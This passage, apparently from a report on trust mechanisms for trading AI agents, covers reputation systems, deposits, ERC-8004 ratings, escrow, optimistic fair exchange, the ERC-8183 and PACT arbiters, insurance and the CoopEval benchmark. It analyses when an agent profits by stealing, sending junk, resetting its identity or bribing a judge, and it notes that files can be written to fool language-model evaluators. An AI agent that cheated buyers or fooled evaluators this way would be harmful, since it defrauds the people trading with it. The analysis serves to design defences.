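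The paper's simulations provide some example figures. An honest agent earns 6 per cent of the money it handles, and a dishonest one can steal 70 per cent. If we scale the figures so that the best-known agent handles 100 per period, a new identity costs 5. Income in the next period is worth 90 per cent as much as income now. If reputations change slowly, and we ignore the little that a restarted agent earns, the choice looks like this:

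| | Agent handling 20 | Agent handling 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying honest | 12 | 60 |
| Value of stealing, after paying for a new identity | 9 | 65 |
| Better choice | Stay honest | Steal |

So the agent with the best reputation steals, unlike the small one. A buyer that saves its largest orders for the most respected seller could be choosing the one with the most reason to cheat.

Write *θ* for the share an agent can steal, *f* for its honest fee and *β* for the discount factor. When reputations change slowly and there is no deposit, a better reputation makes stealing more tempting if

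*θ* > *f* / (1 − *β*).

Here *θ* is 0.7 and the right side is 0.6. If *β* were 0.95, the right side would be 1.2, and a better reputation would make the agent more honest. In the dataset deal, B can keep the whole price by cheating or earn 40 per cent of it by dealing honestly, so reputation works in A's favour if *β* is above 0.6. This is the same threshold as for two agents that trade repeatedly.

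The result depends on agents being patient, and an agent whose owner plans to shut it down soon is not. Buyers can limit their losses by capping how much they entrust to any one seller, as with pairwise credit limits, but each buyer sees only its own share of the total entrusted to that seller.

### What deposits change

Gatta and colleagues also consider a deposit that grows with the agent's business, which the agent always loses if it steals. Suppose the agent deposits 10 per cent of the money it handles, and locking up the deposit costs 3 per cent of its value per period. For the agent handling 100, stealing is now worth 55 and honesty 57, so it stays honest. The deposit can be much smaller than the possible theft because the agent also has future income to lose.

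The cost of locking up money matters because only honest agents keep paying it. If the cost is below 1 − *β* per period, which is 10 per cent here, a larger deposit always makes stealing less attractive. Above that level, a larger deposit can make stealing more attractive to an agent with a lot of business. When reputations hardly change, a larger deposit still never turns an honest agent into a thief, as long as the deposit costs less than the agent's fee. The paper leaves open what happens when the deposit costs more. Paying interest on deposits would reduce the problem.

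Deposits can also make honest agents do worse work, because each extra customer becomes less profitable and the agents have less reason to work hard for good ratings. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents theft. They also find that agents put in less effort when their ratings are already high, and more when a long history makes good ratings more valuable.

In the simulations, stealing was usually profitable in fewer situations when the thief had to start again with no reputation than when it could keep some. A simple average lets a thief keep nearly all of its reputation. If B has 200 ratings that average 95 and then cheats a buyer that rates it 0, its average falls only to 94.5, so buyers need to see proven thefts separately from the average.

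The model assumes that no ratings are false and that every theft becomes known. Gatta and colleagues haven't tested it on data from real agents, so it is more useful for explaining how reputation can fail than for predicting how often it will.

### A record of somebody else's behaviour

A human seller with a good ten-year record will probably behave much the same next week. An AI agent's owner, however, can replace its language model or rewrite its instructions overnight and keep its name. Singh points out that existing ratings then describe the agent as it was before the change. In the standard's discussion thread, also titled *ERC-8004*, a developer objected that an agent's signature doesn't cover the language model its behaviour depends on.

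The average is slow to reveal such a change. Suppose B's 200 ratings average 95 and it switches to a cheaper model whose work deserves 50. After 20 more sales, its average is still 91. Counting only the latest 20 ratings would show the drop, but B would then need only 20 false ratings to replace its whole visible record.

B could publish a hash of its model and instructions with each rating, so that buyers can tell which version was rated. A would need attestation to know that B still runs that version. Resetting B's record after every change would be too strict, because an owner who fixed a fault would be treated as a newcomer again. It may be more sensible to keep one record of the owner's honesty and another of each version's skill.

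The owner can change too. An ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token, and its ratings go with it when it is sold. A cheat can therefore buy a clean history, and Singh advises checking for changes of ownership. But Friedman and Resnick cite a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which sellers who are about to leave the market stay honest because they can sell a good name. This would give an agent a reason to deliver even if its owner plans to shut it down soon.

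A cheat can also escape a bad record by moving to another ledger. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal to link records across ledgers, counts about 200,000 agents on more than 23 ledgers, with each rating confined to the ledger where it was left. Its author has one agent on three ledgers, with three identities and three scores. A seller with a terrible record on Base can therefore look new on Arbitrum without hiding anything.

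### Who scores the agents?

Few buyers will analyse thousands of ratings before spending 100, so companies offer to do the analysis for them. According to SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, most summaries will probably depend on reviewers' reputations or on trusted rating providers. Quicknode (2026) runs a website for browsing ERC-8004 records with its own reputation formula. Helixa gives agents on Base a score from 0 to 100, and RNWY advertises trust scores that "show their math".

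Other services inspect the agent itself. Cronian and Johnson (2026), in *ERC-8126*, define a standard for them that is now final. A provider runs up to five checks and gives each a risk score from 0 (lowest risk) to 100:

- the agent's token contract, if it has one
- its smart contract code, if it lists any
- its picture, for signs of manipulation
- its website, for security flaws
- its wallet's history, including any match in databases of known threats

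The overall score is the average of the checks that apply, which is a poor way to combine risks. If an agent's wallet scores 100, the worst possible result, and the other four checks score 0, the average is 20, which the standard classifies as "Low Risk". An agent can also dilute a bad result by adding items that score 0. If it scores 70 for its wallet and 30 for its website, its average is 50, or "Elevated". Adding a harmless picture and a clean token contract lowers the average to 25, or "Moderate".

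None of the checks shows whether the agent delivers what it sells. B could have a secure website and a spotless wallet and still send a worthless dataset. The standard also leaves much of the scoring to each provider. In the published sample code, every check returns a fixed number.

A is unlikely to notice such problems, because only the holder of the agent's wallet can see the detailed results. A may get the overall score and a cryptographic proof that the checks took place. This keeps attackers from learning about security flaws, but also hides the reasons for the score from the person relying on it.

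Providers may charge for their checks, and the standard describes agents' owners authorising the payments. Owners can choose among competing providers, so a strict provider may lose customers to a lenient one. A single dominant scorer would avoid this competition, but if most buyers followed its scores, it could shut B out of the market by mistake or to favour a rival. Anyone who stole its signing key could make a fraudulent seller look safe to everybody at once. Singh reports that participants in the early discussion of ERC-8004 opposed a single official score partly because it would encourage monopoly. Shared records deter cheating only if most buyers act on them, but that reliance also gives power to whoever interprets the records.

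### Checking whether the authority follows its rules

If A and B must rely on an authority, they may still be able to check its work. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) proposes that marketplaces and groups of companies publish their admission rules and enough data for others to repeat the calculations. The proposal would also apply to Kroehl's own company, MolTrust, which issues credentials and trust scores to agents.

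MolTrust already signs its decisions about whether an action falls within an agent's permissions, and others can repeat those calculations. The new part, the Combined Evidence Protocol, concerns the organisations that rely on a set of rules. It gives a positive result only if all five of these conditions hold:

1. At least 31 days have passed since the limits were published, and no qualified party has vetoed them.
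2. At least 101 organisations have passed a check for false names.
3. They form at least four independent groups.
4. No organisation has more than 10 per cent of the voting weight.
5. No group has more than 33 per cent.

A verifier downloads the data, compares its hash with one on a public ledger, and recomputes the answer. Two organisations belong to the same group if the sets of parties endorsing them overlap by at least 80 per cent, whatever they say about themselves. This makes it harder for one owner to pass off many names as independent supporters. But an owner could still get past this check by keeping the overlap between its names' endorsers to only 70 per cent.

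Kroehl presents the protocol as a way to verify that an authority followed its own admission rules. The five conditions measure whether the rules have broad and independent support, which doesn't directly show that the authority followed them. A seller that the authority has turned away needs the signed decision and the facts behind it to check whether the rules were applied correctly in that case.

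Verifiers also can't detect missing data by repeating the calculation. If the authority leaves a veto or an endorsement out of the file it publishes, they will all get the same wrong answer. In the planned first stage, only verifiers that have signed a data agreement can see the underlying information. Kroehl wants to replace this restriction later with zero-knowledge proofs, so that outsiders can check the result too.

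The protocol isn't in force yet. In June 2026, MolTrust had only dozens of agents, and the required register of organisations did not exist. Kroehl acknowledges that nobody has tested the defences against false names under serious attack. One defence links violations to an agent's owner, so that registering the agent again doesn't erase its history. This would make resetting an identity much harder, but only if MolTrust can tell when two apparent owners are the same.

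## Escrow services, mediators and arbiters

An escrow service holds the money, and sometimes the goods, until someone checks that both sides kept the deal. This brings back the third party that the direct designs try to avoid, but that third party can judge what A and B deliver. A hash lock or a deposit contract can only apply a test that the agents wrote beforehand, so a correctly formatted table of invented numbers can pass. A person or a capable model can open the dataset, notice that the numbers make no sense, and refuse to release the payment.

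### The dataset deal in escrow

A simple escrow service would handle the deal like this:

1. A pays 100 to the service, which tells B that the money is there.
2. B sends the dataset to the service instead of to A.
3. The service examines the data.
4. If the data are good, the service sends them to A and pays B. If not, it deletes them and refunds A.

Neither agent has to go first, but B's incentives now depend on how accurately the service judges the data. Suppose it is right with probability *q*, whether the data are good or bad. B earns 100*q* − 60 on average by doing the work and 100(1 − *q*) by sending junk that costs nothing to make. Honest work therefore pays better only if *q* is above 80 per cent. If the service is right 90 per cent of the time, B earns an average of 30 by working and 10 by sending junk. At 70 per cent, B earns 10 by working and 30 by sending junk. The more the work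 costs relative to its price, the more accurate the service must be.

A service that takes part in every deal is also expensive, and its customers pay for it even when nobody cheats. Micali points out in *Fair Electronic Exchange with Invisible Trusted Parties* that such a service becomes a bottleneck and has to run around the clock, store evidence of every transaction, and insure itself against mistakes.

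### An arbiter that stays in the background

In optimistic fair exchange, the two agents deal directly and call an arbiter only if something goes wrong. Micali's protocol is for certified email, where the sender wants a receipt for a message. If the receipt is also an order to pay 100, B can use the protocol to sell the dataset:

1. B encrypts the dataset and both agents' names so that only the arbiter can read them, and sends this package to A.
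2. A signs the package, which commits it to paying 100 for the contents, and sends B the signature.
3. B sends A the dataset itself. A encrypts it with the arbiter's public key and checks that the result matches the package.
4. If B sends nothing or the wrong file, A sends the package and its own signature to the arbiter.
5. The arbiter decrypts the package, sends the dataset to A and forwards A's signature to B.

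The arbiter forwards the signature because A might otherwise skip step 2 and get the data from the arbiter without giving anything in return. If both agents are honest, the arbiter never learns that the deal took place. Micali suggests that the arbiter charge a modest yearly subscription and bill separately in the rare cases when someone needs it.

This arbiter completes the exchange but doesn't judge the goods. If B encrypts nonsense, A has still signed for it, although A can prove what the package contained. For the arbiter to judge quality as well, the agents would have to let it read the data and cancel the payment.

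The protocol also lets A delay. After step 1, A can wait a month before getting the data from the arbiter, and in the meantime B doesn't know whether it has made a sale. Micali solves this with a cut-off time. In *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters*, Küpçü and Lysyanskaya describe a well-known protocol by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner that instead lets the agent that started the exchange cancel it through the arbiter. The arbiter then refuses any later request to complete it.

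### The cost of waiting

Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* (2003) that the right to cancel creates a new problem. They studied contract-signing protocols with three properties. The protocol is fair, so if one agent gets the other's signature, the other can get the first agent's signature in return. Two honest agents can finish without the arbiter. Either agent can also end the exchange through the arbiter without waiting for the other.

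By the theorem, if one agent, A, prefers waiting to calling the arbiter, the other will at some point be able to decide alone whether the deal goes ahead.

1. At first, B can't get A's signature without A's help. At some point A sends a message that gives B its first chance to do so.
2. Just before that message, B could already end the exchange through the arbiter. B had no way to get A's signature then, so ending the exchange meant cancelling it.
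3. A's message doesn't remove this option. B can pretend that the message never arrived, and A is still waiting, so it doesn't tell the arbiter otherwise.
4. B can also complete the deal by carrying on as normal.

Chadha and colleagues describe a stockbroker who offers shares at a fixed price. Once the buyer has committed, the broker looks for someone willing to sell the shares for less. If the broker finds nobody, it falsely tells the arbiter that the buyer never replied, and the arbiter cancels the trade. B could likewise use A's commitment to pay 100 as a fallback while it looks for a buyer who will pay more for exclusive access.

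Changing who starts doesn't help, because the advantage goes to whichever agent is less willing to wait. A can reduce that advantage by calling the arbiter sooner. If A waits ten seconds, B has only ten seconds to find a better offer, but A will sometimes pay for an arbiter because of a slow connection.

The protocol can at least stop B from proving that it has this choice. Otherwise B could show a rival buyer A's commitment and ask for a higher bid. Chadha and colleagues argue that this weaker protection, called abuse-freeness, is the most such a protocol can offer.

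### Why several arbiters have to talk to each other

A and B may not want to rely on one arbiter, so they might divide the job among three and let any two complete the exchange. But the arbiters can then reach different decisions. Suppose each arbiter can release one share of the dataset's key to A and one share of the payment signature to B, and any two shares of the key or signature are enough to recover it. B cancels with the first arbiter. A then asks the second to complete the deal, and the second releases its shares to both agents. The third is corrupt and releases a share only to B. B now has two shares of the payment signature, but A has only one share of the key and can't read the data.

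Küpçü and Lysyanskaya proved in 2010 that if the arbiters don't communicate and have no common deadline, any exchange of the usual kind is fair only if all of them are honest. Using three arbiters is then worse than using one, because any of the three can make the exchange unfair.

Synchronised clocks avoid the problem by letting all the arbiters stop accepting requests at the same time. The arbiters can instead agree on each decision, but the number of messages then grows with the square of the number of arbiters. A smart contract works this way, because the computers behind its ledger agree on one result.

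### Arbiters for software agents

Several designs from 2026 add a judge to deals between agents. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Ethereum standard for jobs paid from escrow. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026) describes a contract system that pays quickly and allows challenges afterwards. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, which adds insurance. The Legal Context Protocol connects agents' deals to ordinary arbitration.

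| Design | Who judges | Who pays | What stops the judge from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8183 | One evaluator, named when the buyer creates the job | The seller, out of the price, if there is a fee | Nothing in the standard itself |
| PACT | A repeatable test, attested hardware, a cryptographic proof or a jury | Fees are left open; a cheating seller's deposit covers the challenger's costs | Jurors on the losing side forfeit deposits |
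| Agentic Risk Standard | An evaluator or arbiter | The user pays for insurance; nobody is named to pay the evaluator | No penalty is specified |
| Legal Context Protocol | Whoever the contract names, such as an arbitrator | The parties to the dispute | Courts can set aside a corrupt award |

Under **ERC-8183**, a draft standard, A creates a job, names an evaluator and puts 100 into a contract. B submits a reference to its work, such as the file's hash. Only the evaluator can then approve the work, which pays B, or reject it, which refunds A. A can't take the money back while B is working.

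The evaluator can be a person, a program or A itself. If A is the evaluator and has already received the data, it can reject them and keep both the data and the money, so the contract hasn't solved the original problem. Even an independent evaluator can harm B by doing nothing, because after a deadline anyone can trigger a refund to A, even if B delivered on time. B should check who the evaluator is before starting work and allow plenty of time for the evaluation.

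The published sample code can also give the evaluator a reason to approve bad work, because it pays a percentage of the price on approval and nothing on rejection. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can decide arbitrarily and that the contract provides no appeal. They recommend using reputation or deposits for valuable jobs.

The sample code also has an administrator who can replace the program or change the fees after A has paid. Because the contract calculates the fees on approval, the administrator could raise them to 100 per cent and take B's entire payment. Anyone using this code would need to check who controls that role.

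One developer in the standard's discussion thread, also titled *ERC-8183*, proposed requiring evaluators to lock up a deposit and assigning them at random, so that buyers can't choose a friend. Another developer tested an evaluator made up of three language models. Two models approved the work and one found too little evidence, so the system rejected it.

Requiring all three models to agree penalises honest sellers. If each model wrongly rejects good work 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, good work passes only 73 per cent of the time. A majority vote would raise this to 97 per cent, and would pass about 3 per cent of junk if each model wrongly accepts junk 10 per cent of the time. But real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since a file written to fool one language model may well fool the others.

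Sharma's PACT draft has sellers submit sealed bids. The lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest price, so sellers have no reason to misstate their costs. This also avoids a negotiation in which one agent could manipulate the other. However, a seller who plans to send junk has almost no costs and can easily bid lowest, so the deposit has to be large enough to deter such sellers.

A service called a facilitator holds A's money and B's deposit. It has to follow the contract and can't decide disputes. It normally pays B on delivery, and then anyone can challenge the work for a set period. The challenger also puts up a deposit and loses it if the challenge fails.

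The evidence a challenger needs depends on the type of work. For a program or a data conversion, the challenger can run the job again and show that the results differ. Attested hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can show which model produced an output, although Sharma considers the proofs practical only for models up to about a billion parameters. If the complaint is that the numbers are invented, a jury or an outside service has to decide. Such a service could be based on Kotecha's *Agentic Dispute Protocol*, which aims to settle disputes in days.

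Jurors who vote with the losing side forfeit their deposits, so they have an incentive to vote as they expect the others to. Usually this is also the honest vote. But if most jurors glance at a table and see nothing wrong, a careful juror who finds invented numbers could lose their deposit for reporting them.

A winning challenge may not get A's money back either. The facilitator reverses only payments that B hasn't spent, so B can prevent a reversal by moving the 100 elsewhere straight away. The draft uses B's deposit to cover the challenger's costs and a small reward, and sends the rest to a neutral recipient, which discourages false complaints. But if B's deposit is 120 and the reward is 5 per cent, A gets 6 plus its costs and may still lose the 100. A would be safer if the contract held the payment until the challenge period ended.

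### Insurance for money in an agent's hands

Escrow can hold an agent's fee, but not money the agent needs to do the job. Hua and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The agent's $2 fee stays in escrow. An underwriter, a company that insures the transaction, charges the customer a $0.20 premium and has the agent lock up $1. If the agent loses the $10, the underwriter pays the customer and keeps the $1, so it loses $9. It breaks even if about one transaction in 45 fails.

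The dataset deal wouldn't need this insurance, because B can work without A's money. The insurance would be useful if A gave a purchasing agent 1,000 to find and buy data.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 transactions with an average failure rate of 15 per cent. They varied the underwriter's margin, the amount it adds to the expected cost of claims.

| Underwriter | Customers who choose cover | Reduction in customers' losses | Underwriter's final balance |
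|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the risks, no margin | 45% | 61% | −1,412 |
| Knows the risks, 100% margin | 13% | 24% | Positive |
| Misses every risk, no margin | 82% | Up to 91% | −67,483 |

The last underwriter is popular because it charges nothing. In a real market, it would go bankrupt and leave its later customers without cover. The loss figures also leave out the premiums customers paid, which makes the insurance look better for them than it was.

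The simulation assumes that everyone learns whether a transaction really failed. In practice, the evaluator decides this, which determines whether the underwriter has to pay. An evaluator chosen by the underwriter would have a reason to reject claims, and Hua and colleagues don't specify any penalty for a dishonest evaluator. They regard estimating risks, rather than moving money, as the main obstacle.

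### Arbitration that courts will enforce

In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a US organisation that has handled disputes for a century, launched the Legal Context Protocol with the company Integra Ledger and others (*AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*). The protocol is free to adopt, and a business using it publishes a file specifying for agents which terms and which country's law apply. The AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains that agents' own records of a deal may be incomplete or contradictory, so the protocol aims to make the terms easy to find beforehand and to prove later.

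The file can also say how to settle disputes. If the parties choose the AAA, its arbitrators can issue an award that courts in more than 170 countries will enforce under an international treaty. A court can take money from B's owner even if B has no deposit, but A must be able to identify the owner.

Arbitration also costs too much for most small deals. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* documentation notes this and suggests that, for large numbers of cheap transactions, trusted software could compare what the seller promised with what it delivered. It also lists escrow as an option and leaves the choice to the parties.

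Automation may make arbitration cheaper. In 2025, the AAA introduced an AI arbitrator, supervised by human arbitrators, for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone (Law360, *The AI Arbitrator*, 2025). A similar process could suit a dispute over a dataset, since the order, the file and the messages are already digital.

### Testing mediators on language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to get language models to cooperate. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other's price. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

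- With **repetition**, the same players met again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and saw the results of the last three rounds.
- With **reputation**, players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's recent history. In one version, they also saw the history of that partner's earlier partners.
- With a **mediator**, players could let a third party choose for them by a published rule. For example, it might cooperate for everyone if all players used it, and otherwise defect for those who did.
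- With a **contract**, players agreed on payments that depended on their actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, having a defector pay the other player 2 points is enough to make cooperation the better choice.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. Results are scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the results after a simulation in which more successful models became more common.

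| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, longer history | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation, so the differences come from how the models used them. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to hand their decision to a mediator when this would have helped them. Once selection had largely removed such models, mediators did as well as contracts. Repetition did nearly as well, even though it involves no one to enforce promises.

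Reputation did badly even though the records were accurate and nobody could use a false name. The models were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. Real registries contain false ratings and could easily do worse. Newer models may handle reputation better, and how the researchers presented the histories may also have affected the results.

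Contracts didn't benefit all models equally. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because other players paid it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes too nice in these games.

The mediators and contracts in the benchmark were free, always accurate and impossible to bribe. They also had exact information about what each player did, whereas an evaluator has to work out whether a dataset is genuine. The scores therefore show how much a perfect intermediary could help, and a real one would help less.

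### When an intermediary is worth its fee

An escrow service is worth using only if it costs less than the 90 that A and B gain together. If they can agree on a test that a program can run, a cheaper hash-locked sale may give them most of the same protection for the price of a few ledger transactions. Regular partners can rely on the prospect of future business instead. A judge is most useful for a single, valuable order whose quality an expert can assess quickly.

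Calling in an arbiter only when there is a dispute usually costs less than having a judge examine every deal. If examining a dataset costs 20 and 5 per cent of deals end in a dispute (the top of the range reported for trades on Bisq), the arbiter costs an average of 1 per deal. But the arbiter needs money to award, so the payment or a deposit from B has to stay locked until A has had time to complain.

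The judge becomes the weakest point when a bribe is worth more than the judge's future fees. B gains 60 by sending junk, so it could offer the judge up to 60 to approve it. A judge that earns 5 per deal, and would certainly lose all its business if it took the bribe, has to expect at least 13 deals, including this one, to stay honest. If the chance of being caught is only one half, it has to expect 25 deals. For a deal a hundred times larger at the same flat fee, with certain detection, it would need about 1,200. A percentage fee avoids this because the judge's income grows with the possible bribes.

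More business also gives a judge more to gain by cheating, as it does for highly rated sellers. With 1,000 open cases, a judge could take up to 60,000 in bribes and lose its reputation only once. Agents should therefore consider how much a judge has under review at one time, as well as its record.

For the dataset, A and B could keep the money in a smart contract, as with an Airlock, so that the judge never holds it. They could pick the judge at random from a list they both accept, and pay it the same fee for either verdict. For a large order, they could also allow an appeal to a second judge, so that B would have to bribe both.
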